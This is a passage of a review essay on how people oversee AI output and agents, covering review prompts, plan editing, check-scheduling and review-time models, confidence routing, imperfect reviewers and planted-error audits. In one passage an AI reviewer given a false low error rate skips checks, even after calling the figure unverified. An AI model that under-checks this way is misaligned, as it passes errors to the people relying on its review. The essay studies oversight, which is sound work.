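He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans seemed plausible. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in the same main step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so it carried out only one transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, but someone who read the plan as ordinary instructions would see nothing wrong. People who could only approve actions could not repair the plan, and none of them completed the task correctly.

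In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could review the assistant's actions, they could compare the itinerary with the request, and success was roughly four to seven times as common. More than three-quarters of them still failed. This was the only task in which reviewing actions significantly improved the result.

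Designers can ask people questions about a plan instead of letting them edit it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft produced by an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps). One group only had to click "Proceed" before giving feedback. A second had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A third had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth answered both kinds of question.

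The group that identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that imagined a changed step missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". The abstract's conclusion that questions about assumptions were the most effective matches this ranking, but the comparison with the "Proceed" group does not show that they were better than no questions.

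The regression in the same paper contradicts this ranking, giving the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group. It also contradicts the raw results by making tasks with errors look easier than error-free ones. The researchers may have coded accuracy in reverse. If so, the regression would support the assumption questions.

Participants thought that imagining a changed step was more helpful, but those who did it missed the most errors. Questions about a changed step can direct effort away from the mistake. For example, a user may carefully work out what would happen if step four failed when the problem is that step three should not be there. Neither kind of question points directly to a missing step, because both start from steps already in the plan.

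Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment with data analysts had a similar result. Being able to edit assumptions and plans increased the analysts' sense of control but did not clearly improve correctness.

### Making errors cheaper to find

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. It could also explain its answer by highlighting a path. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person who followed it could find the error.

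Vasconcelos and colleagues studied maze tasks in which a person could solve the maze alone, check the AI's path or accept its answer unchecked. They predicted that an explanation would help only if it made checking much easier than solving. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path as an explanation made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted path in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a long time to solve.

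The form of the explanation mattered too. In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the path. These directions contained the same information, but the user had to translate each word into a step. The written directions were no better than no explanation.

In a further test with large mazes, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but they made only about 45 such decisions, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent. The researchers also already knew where each error was, and real software often lacks this information. An AI that could reliably mark its own errors could correct many of them before a person saw them.

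Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. Beck and colleagues found no such effect of money, but they offered a £0.75 bonus only to the most accurate 10% of participants, so the average expected bonus was less than a penny per table. Their participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do better, whereas anyone who looks closely enough can see a maze path crossing a wall.

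For documents, the equivalent of a highlighted path is a direct link from each claim to its source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that gives lawyers such links. A deposition is a witness's testimony under oath before a trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. In one example, a summary includes the claim that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The system flags that the cited lines support the amount but do not mention life insurance.

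The prototype also lists facts from the transcript that the summary leaves out, which could help reviewers catch omissions. But an LLM extracts the facts and checks the citations, so any fact it misses will not appear on the list. Farzi and colleagues describe the system but do not test whether lawyers catch more errors with it.

### Drawing attention to the decisive fact

Users don't always read the evidence in a prompt. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013) tested ways to draw their attention to it in security prompts. These prompts often contain one detail that should settle the decision, such as the name of the company that made a piece of software. Some of the tested designs only highlighted this detail, while others briefly prevented the user from continuing to direct attention to it.

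In two experiments, people tried to complete an online task that seemed to require new software, and the installation prompt contained clues that the software might be harmful. People were significantly less likely to ignore the clues when the prompt was designed to hold them back than when they saw an ordinary prompt. In a third experiment, the researchers first accustomed people to a prompt whose highlighted field did not matter, then put important information in that field. The designs that held people back made them two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

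Unlike typing "confirm", the interruption directs the user to something that changes with each request. An agent could likewise make the user look at the recipient's address before it sends a file. But this works only if the designer knows in advance which detail will be decisive. Looking at the address would not have exposed the invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' auditor example.

When the designer cannot predict the decisive detail, another model can look for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to critique computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, so the model did most of the detection, but the people helped by removing some of its false alarms.

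Newer systems, such as Du and colleagues' checker for AutoML decisions and EduPanel for teaching videos, have extended this approach from code to other work. A critique can save a reviewer from searching an entire document, but it also gives them a second automated output to judge. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to find an error may also be unable to tell whether the critique is right.

### Effort on the evidence and effort on the interface

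The main experiments differ in their tasks and measures, so the table gives only the direction of each result.

| What the person had to do | Errors missed | Effect on correct items or overall results |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the right value when objecting (Beck and colleagues) | More | Fewer false alarms |
| Decide first, wait or ask for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Fewer | No clear change overall |
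| Edit the agent's plan (He and colleagues) | No consistent change | Correct plans became worse |
| Review each action (He and colleagues) | Fewer in one task | No clear change overall |
| Identify an assumption in a plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | No clear change from no questions | No clear change |
| Follow a highlighted path in a large maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fewer | Higher accuracy |

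People generally catch more errors when they put their effort into examining the evidence for a decision rather than operating the interface. Comparing an itinerary with the request, for example, is a way of examining the evidence. Moving and splitting the steps of a plan can take just as much work without helping the user find the mistake.

Beck and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, because entering the right value means going back to the table, which contains the evidence. However, only people who objected had to do so. This made objecting more work than accepting, and people objected less. If every participant had read the value from the table before seeing the AI's answer, accepting and objecting would have taken the same work. Beck and colleagues suggest another solution, in which one group judges the values and another corrects those the first rejects. They also ask whether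 loan officers would reject fewer AI recommendations if each rejection required extra paperwork.

The 30-second wait is harder to explain, because it did not require people to do anything with the evidence. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer while they waited, which they could do because the photograph was already on the screen. The experiment did not measure what people did during the wait, so this explanation is a guess. A delay on a prompt that shows only an unfamiliar command would give the user nothing comparable to think about.

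Easy access to evidence does not always help either. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, linking each requirement to the agent's evidence did not change the catch rate. Many participants were already checking carefully, so effort may not have been the main reason they missed errors.

The result for the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment is the hardest to explain. They decided first and then judged the LLM's sources, two of the steps that should help most, yet wrong advice still made their answers worse. One possible reason is that the LLM had chosen those sources, and evidence selected by the system under review may contain nothing that contradicts it. A photograph of a meal, the original emissions table or the user's own request gives a reviewer something more independent to check against.

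For the telephone company's cancellation model, changing the "closing code" column from a number to a category would be active involvement, but it would leave the leak in place. A better confirmation step might require the user to state, before seeing the model's score, when staff enter the value in each of the model's most important columns. A correct answer for the closing code would have to state that staff enter it only after a customer leaves. The step would require the same work for harmless columns as for harmful ones, so it would not discourage objections. It would still fail if the user did not know the answer and guessed.

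## How often and how long should a person check?

Even a well-designed check takes time, so someone has to decide when an agent should stop and ask, how long a reviewer should look, and which decisions need review. Researchers have modeled each of these choices mathematically. The models give precise answers, but those answers depend on assumptions about the reviewer.

### When an agent should stop and ask

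If an agent asks the user to confirm every step, the user spends time on steps that went well, but if it asks only at the end, it may have built the whole task on a mistake in the first step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least time.

They began by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

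- **Confirm:** compare the current state with what the agent was supposed to do.
- **Diagnose:** return to the last confirmed point and inspect each step until the first wrong one.
- **Correct:** tell the agent what went wrong.
- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Frequent stops add time for confirming, while rare stops add time for diagnosing and redoing. The model adds these up in a recursion, a formula that refers back to itself:

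*T*(*i*, *j*) = *a* + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *E*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [*D* + *C* + *W* + *E*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is the last step the user has confirmed (0 at the start), and *j* is the step after which the agent next stops.
- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time from there to a correct finish.
- *a* is the time for one confirmation.
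- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right.
- *F*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one.
- *D*, *C* and *W* are the times to diagnose the error, correct it, and wait for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *E*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* onwards, using the best next stop. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

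Zhou and colleagues work through a task of five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so the chance that all five are right is their product, about 32%. They count one unit of time for each confirmation, each inspected step and each redone step. They leave out correction time because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it, so it does not affect where the confirmations should go.

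The calculation starts from the end. Once the user has confirmed step 4, only step 5 remains, and confirming it takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong. In that case, the user spends one unit inspecting it and one redoing it, and must then confirm it again. The expected number of units is therefore *E*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *E*(4)), which gives 1.53.

Working backwards in this way shows that the agent should stop after steps 2 and 5, which takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for stopping after every step and 9.7 for stopping only at the end. The early stop helps because the first two steps have only a 49% chance of both being right, while the last three have a 65% chance of all being right. If the user finds that step 2 was the first wrong one, the best next stop is after step 3. The published description seems to number its starting points by the step about to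 run, so readers could mistakenly think the agent stops after step 3 in every run.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model by asking 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with stops chosen by the model and once with a single check at the end. Both runs contained an error at the same point.

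The chosen stops cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was 38% shorter, because users had fewer steps to consider at once. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate stops.

This comparison covers only runs that contained an error. With the step reliabilities the researchers used, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and an extra stop in those runs only adds time. The time saved in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller. The participants also did not try stopping after every step, though simulations suggest that this would have been slower too.

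The best number of stops for human review falls as agents become more reliable. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the model places a stop after nearly every step if each step is at most 70% reliable, but only at the end if each is 99% reliable. It also places stops closer together around a group of unreliable steps.

However, the model measures losses only in time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. An agent that has emailed the wrong date to eleven people cannot take the message back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory stops before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is.

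### How long to look

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the review of AI output, using the example of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks an AI draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks faster but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

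The model uses five quantities:

- *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- *c* is the number of minutes that an escaped error costs someone later.

The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*). If *k* is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, with fewer found in each additional minute.

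After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is *q* × exp(−*V*/*k*). The next minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/*k*, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to

*q*\* = *k*/(*c* − *R*).

Reaching that point takes *V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*\*) minutes. If *q* is already below *q*\*, the reviewer should not check at all.

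Suppose *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, or ten hours. Then *q*\* is 5/590, or 0.85%. The table shows the best check for drafts of different quality.

| Drafts with an error (*q*) | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
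| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In the first three rows, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors. The reviewer always stops when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, and reaches that point sooner with better drafts. Escaped errors fall only when the AI becomes good enough that checking is no longer worth the time.

Making errors easier to find shortens the best check length and reduces the number of errors that escape. If better links to the sources halved *k* to 2.5 minutes, the best check length at a 5% error rate would fall from 8.9 to 6.2 minutes, and escaped errors would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%.

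To stop checking, an organisation has to know that the drafts' error rate is below *q*\*. If it checks *n* drafts of the same kind and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident of this only when (1 − *q*\*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which takes 352 drafts in the example. A high score on a general benchmark is not a substitute, because the error rate may differ on this kind of task.

Lijo also calculates how much time a reviewer loses by trusting an AI too much. Suppose that 20% of drafts contain an error, but the reviewer believes that only 2% do. They check each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. They save about 12 minutes per draft, including time on repairs they no longer make, but the extra errors take up about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes.

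The exact formulas depend on the assumed shape of the search. With two other shapes, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and escaped errors no longer stayed constant. In all 12 comparisons Lijo ran, over-trust still made the work neither slower nor better. The model also assumes at most one important error per draft and no false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that, in the formula, a reviewer can find any error given enough time. A user who has never heard of target leakage will not find it by looking at the screen for another ten minutes. If the reviewer could recognise only half of the errors, the best check at a 5% error rate would last 5.4 minutes, and 3.35% of drafts would go out with an error. The reviewer could never have found most of those errors, so a better AI would reduce escaped errors after all.

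Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had a planted error, and Claude could look up one line of a filing at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

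The stated error rate strongly affected how much the reviewer checked. At 2%, the reviewer checked no figures in three-quarters of the reviews. At 10% or more, the reviewer checked all nine figures every time. The model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the reviews the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none.

In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before. Based on the times given in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

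The reviewer was a single AI model that had the costs in its instructions and often wrote out the arithmetic, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The test also could not show whether escaped errors level off at *q*\*, because nine lookups exposed every planted error.

In an experiment that Lijo cites, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without it, but only 60% gave the right answer, compared with 84.5%. This could reflect over-trust, or it could be that participants knew a wrong answer in an experiment would have little consequence for them.

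### Which decisions to send to a person

An organisation with thousands of automated decisions may not have time to check each one for even a minute. It can automatically accept decisions with high confidence scores and send the others to a person. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) does this for a public collection of data on how batteries age. LLM agents extract facts such as a battery's chemistry from web pages and papers, and give each fact a confidence score from 0 to 1.

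The system accepts a fact if its score is at least a threshold, τ. Two numbers describe the result:

- Coverage, cov(τ), is the share of decisions that the system accepts automatically.
- Risk, risk(τ), is the error rate among those decisions.

If reviewers are always right, the only errors left are those the system accepted itself. The residual error rate is then cov(τ) × risk(τ), the share of decisions the system accepts times the error rate among them. Human work is proportional to 1 − cov(τ). Raising the threshold τ usually lowers risk but sends more decisions to people. Zhu and colleagues choose the threshold that meets a residual error target with the least review. They set stricter thresholds for the facts that matter most, such as chemistry and capacity.

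In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model answered 1,218 test prompts and got 89 (7.31%) wrong. Only 25 of those errors were among its 975 most confident answers. Setting the confidence threshold to accept those 975 answers without review gives 80% coverage, 2.56% risk and a residual error rate of 2.05%. A reviewer who is always right would remove 72% of the errors by checking the least confident fifth of the answers.

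This works only if the software's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Two systems can be almost equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence does this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% with human help required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

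Confidence routing does not catch mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. The telephone company's model, for example, would predict with high confidence that every current customer will stay, so none of its wrong predictions would reach a person.

Routing can also change how reviewers work. A system may hide its doubtful predictions to avoid misleading the reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. Hiding the predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more cases of disease.

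### What changes if the reviewer misses half of the errors

In most of the experiments on finished AI work, reviewers missed about half of the errors or more. The scheduling model and the routing formula both assume that reviewers never make mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work.

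To allow for this, let *h* be the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the error rate among the decisions sent to the reviewer. The residual error rate becomes

cov(τ) × risk(τ) + (1 − cov(τ)) × *r* × (1 − *h*).

In the example, the 243 least confident answers contain 64 errors, so *r* is 26%. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% misses 32 of them. The software accepted another 25 errors, so 57 remain in total, and the residual error rate is 4.7% instead of 2.05%.

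The next table also shows a stricter threshold, at which the software accepts only its 427 most confident answers, all of which were correct. The last column is for a reviewer who also replaces 10% of the correct answers with wrong ones.

| Answers sent to the reviewer | Errors left by a perfect reviewer | Errors left if the reviewer catches half | Errors left if the reviewer also spoils 10% of correct answers |
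|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,218 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| 243 (20%) | 25 | 57 | 75 |
| 791 (65%) | 0 | 45 | 115 |

If reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check, reviewing more decisions lowers the error rate. If they catch only 50%, half of the original errors remain even when they check everything, so no threshold can bring the rate below about 3.7%. An organisation that promised at most 2.5% would therefore miss its target, even if a calculation that assumed perfect review showed that it had met it.

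If the reviewer also raises false alarms, more review can make the results worse. The extra 548 answers in the last row contain only 25 errors. The reviewer catches about 12 of these but makes about 52 correct answers wrong. The reviewer's changes cause this harm only if they take effect without a second check.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a rule that takes this into account. An item should go to a person only if its chance of being wrong exceeds the chance that it will still be wrong after review, plus the cost of the review divided by the cost of an error. If a review takes 5 minutes and an error costs 600 minutes, the reviewer from the last column should see only items with at least an 18% chance of being wrong. The 243 least confident answers meet that threshold on average, but the next 548, with an error rate of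 4.6%, do not.

A test with a second AI model as the reviewer shows the same pattern. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* also describes sending a model's least confident answers to a larger model, which was less accurate than the first on this task (87.5% compared with 92.7%). Sending 10% of the answers raised the combined accuracy slightly, to 93.4%, but sending 50% lowered it to 87.7%.

Other estimates of the benefit of targeted review shrink when the reviewer misses errors. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a routing system sends about 861 of 1,425 errors to review. A perfect reviewer would leave about 564 errors, and one who caught half of those sent to review would leave about 995.

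Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, used an LLM to decide which translations of sentences into logical formulas a person should check first. In one set of 275 items, 42.5% were wrong. A simulated annotator who never errs had to review about 20% of the items in the LLM's order to bring the set to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% of the items in random order. With an annotator who corrected only half of the wrong items, accuracy in random order would reach only 79% after they had checked everything. At first, even the two experienced people who corrected the set disagreed about whether 9% of the formulas were right.

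Some models allow for imperfect checks. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates checks on applications for food assistance in the United States. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a ten-minute check of one part of a case corrects the errors there half of the time, and that a five-minute check of a problem flagged by AI corrects it 80% of the time. Nobody has tested the AI system. Twenty-seven jurisdictions had payment error rates of at least 6%, and combining AI flags with risk scores brought 26 of them below that level in the simulation. The exception was the District of Columbia, which needed to remove 57% of its payment errors by value. The simulated reviews removed only 55%, partly because some checks failed.

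The results for the five-step agent task also change if each check has only a 50% chance of revealing an error. The last column of this table is based on the assumptions that each check is an independent chance to notice an error and that a user who notices one always finds the step where it began.

| When the agent stops | Expected time with a perfect reviewer | Runs that end with an error if each check catches half |
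|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 9.7 units | 46% |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units | 34% |
| After every step | 9.0 units | 17% |

The fastest schedule is no longer clearly the best, because later stops give the user another chance to notice errors they missed. Stopping after every step takes 20% longer with a perfect reviewer but halves the share of runs that end with an error. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of frequent stops, because someone who does not recognise an error at one stop may not recognise it at the next, and approval fatigue may lower the catch rate as stops become more frequent.

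*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) accounts for errors that reviewers miss by including in its schedule a factor for how much error remains after each human check. To use such a factor, an organisation needs to estimate how much its own reviewers miss.

Imperfect checks also affect when an organisation can stop checking. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts assumes that an audit finds every error. If the auditors catch only half of the errors, a draft that looks clean is weaker evidence, and the organisation needs 706 of them to be equally confident that its error rate is below 0.85%.

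## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are checking?

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it can't show whether reviewers are checking. Suppose 70 of 1,000 decisions should be refused. Three very different reviewers could each approve 930 of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 | 93% |
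| Refuses 70 decisions at random | About 5 of 70 (7%) | About 65 | 93% |
| Refuses only correct decisions | 0 of 70 (0%) | 70 | 93% |

If *p* is the share of wrong decisions, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the approval rate is 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Even an organisation that knows *p* cannot work out *c* from the approval rate alone, because *f* is also unknown.

An organisation that knows its error rate, *p*, can work out the highest possible catch rate. If 70 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers refuse only 30, they have caught at most 43% of the errors. But organisations rarely know *p*. Nobody has published it for the permission prompts in Claude Code, so the 93% approval rate there could reflect excellent or useless review.

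An organisation can use planted errors and blind second reviews to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. Time per decision, the share of objections that prove right, and errors found later are easier to collect, but they can only suggest that there is a problem.

### Planted errors in airport screening

Airport X-ray screening has one of the longest-running programmes of planted errors. The contractor QinetiQ has supported the UK's regulated programme for over 20 years, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea of planting errors to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

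In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener must examine the bag again without the added item. If not, staff search the bag. The software records the share of added items that each screener catches, and EU rules prescribe extra training for anyone below a set threshold. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which should help them stay alert.

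In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated how many images each screener must see before the scores reliably separate good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but the usual advice is at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener.

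Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. The test had become too easy, with most screeners' scores bunching near the top as the average catch rate rose past 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have recognised images they had seen before.

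Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The scores can therefore help an airport compare screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items in the covert tests.

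One objection is that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a working airport. About one image in six looked wrong in some way, such as showing a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned items were easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

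A more serious objection is that the scores often leave out false alarms. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, many of them for oversized liquids, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. Screeners who only ever see artificial threats may also come to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted item.

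Programmes can also fail for administrative reasons. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined testing by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no data on planted images in 2013. At some of these airports, the TSA had turned the planted images off because the software did not work with new X-ray machines.

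The TSA also ran covert tests with local staff. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Managers at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed after the TSA discussed the contractor's results with local managers.

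### How precise a planted-error test can be

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. A common formula for this range is the Wilson interval:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the measured catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

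| Planted errors caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 480 of 800 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many errors. Fifty errors are enough to show that a reviewer who catches 5% is barely checking, but not to rank two ordinary reviewers. If one catches 30 and another 36, the difference could easily be chance. An organisation can get a useful figure sooner by pooling a team's results, though this can hide one person who approves everything.

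The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants, for example, caught far more wrong digits than errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules. A test that planted only wrong digits would have overstated how well they caught errors in general, however narrow the interval.

### Planting errors in AI review

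Companies that hire people to label data for machine learning often mix in "gold" questions with known answers. It is hard to find public accounts of organisations using similar tests on staff who approve agents' actions or finished AI work. Researchers have reported planting errors in AI output for reviewers to catch, such as in patient messages and video scores, but mostly in one-off experiments.

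An organisation could adapt the airport procedure by planting errors among the items its reviewers check. These errors must never take effect, so the software would have to cancel a planted request after the reviewer approved it, or restore the correct version of a document before anyone used it. The reviewer should then find out what they missed. Someone outside the team should choose the errors, since managers whose own results are at stake may not keep the test secret. The organisation should also have someone verify a sample of unaltered items to measure false alarms.

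How long this test takes depends on how many items reviewers check. Someone who checks 40 items a day, one of them planted, takes ten weeks to see 50 planted errors. If planted errors are much more frequent, the reviewer may start looking for them and work differently from usual. Inventing realistic errors also takes expertise, especially errors that look like good results, such as the telephone company's closing code.

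### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another person checks a random sample of the reviewed decisions without seeing the original verdicts, and an expert settles any disagreements. This measures how reviewers handle real errors, so the organisation doesn't need to plant any.

Suppose both reviewers check the same 500 decisions. The original reviewer catches 12 errors and the second catches 10, including eight that the original reviewer also caught. The original reviewer has therefore caught eight of the ten errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8, or 15. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so both missed about one.

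This calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss the errors the first one missed than any others. But two reviewers who don't know when staff enter the closing code would both approve the leaking model. If there were ten more errors that neither had the knowledge to recognise, the original reviewer's true catch rate would be 12 of 25, or 48%.

The method also takes a lot of work for little information when errors are rare. In the example, the second reviewer checks 500 decisions to produce ten useful ones, and the 95% interval around eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for auditing AI models. No method can detect that a model's stated confidence is inaccurate until the number of labelled cases multiplied by the model's error rate reaches about one. For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, that means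 about 1,000 labelled cases.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show who was right. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

A second review is good at exposing one person's lapses. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system for transcribing old French medical directories. Two AI models read each entry, and a person settles the fields on which they differ. A separate pair of models and another person repeat the work, and a final reviewer resolves the remaining conflicts. On a test page with about 380 fields, the final reviewer corrected 16. Comparing the two versions also revealed that one annotator had accidentally left every field of an entry blank. The test was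 not fully independent, because the final reviewer was one of the two annotators. The system also sends people a random sample of the fields on which the models agree, in case both models made the same mistake.

### Time, objections and errors found later

Software can record how long each decision takes at almost no cost. A very short time can prove that nobody checked, since no one can read a forty-page report in four seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence of checking, because a reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else, or may have waited before clicking because they knew their employer tracks the times.

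Faster review isn't necessarily worse either. Hossain and colleagues' participants decided slightly faster when shown a stated consequence than when shown the full log, and were no worse at catching harmful requests. Review time is most useful for comparing reviewers on the same kind of item, or for noticing a sudden drop after the workload rises.

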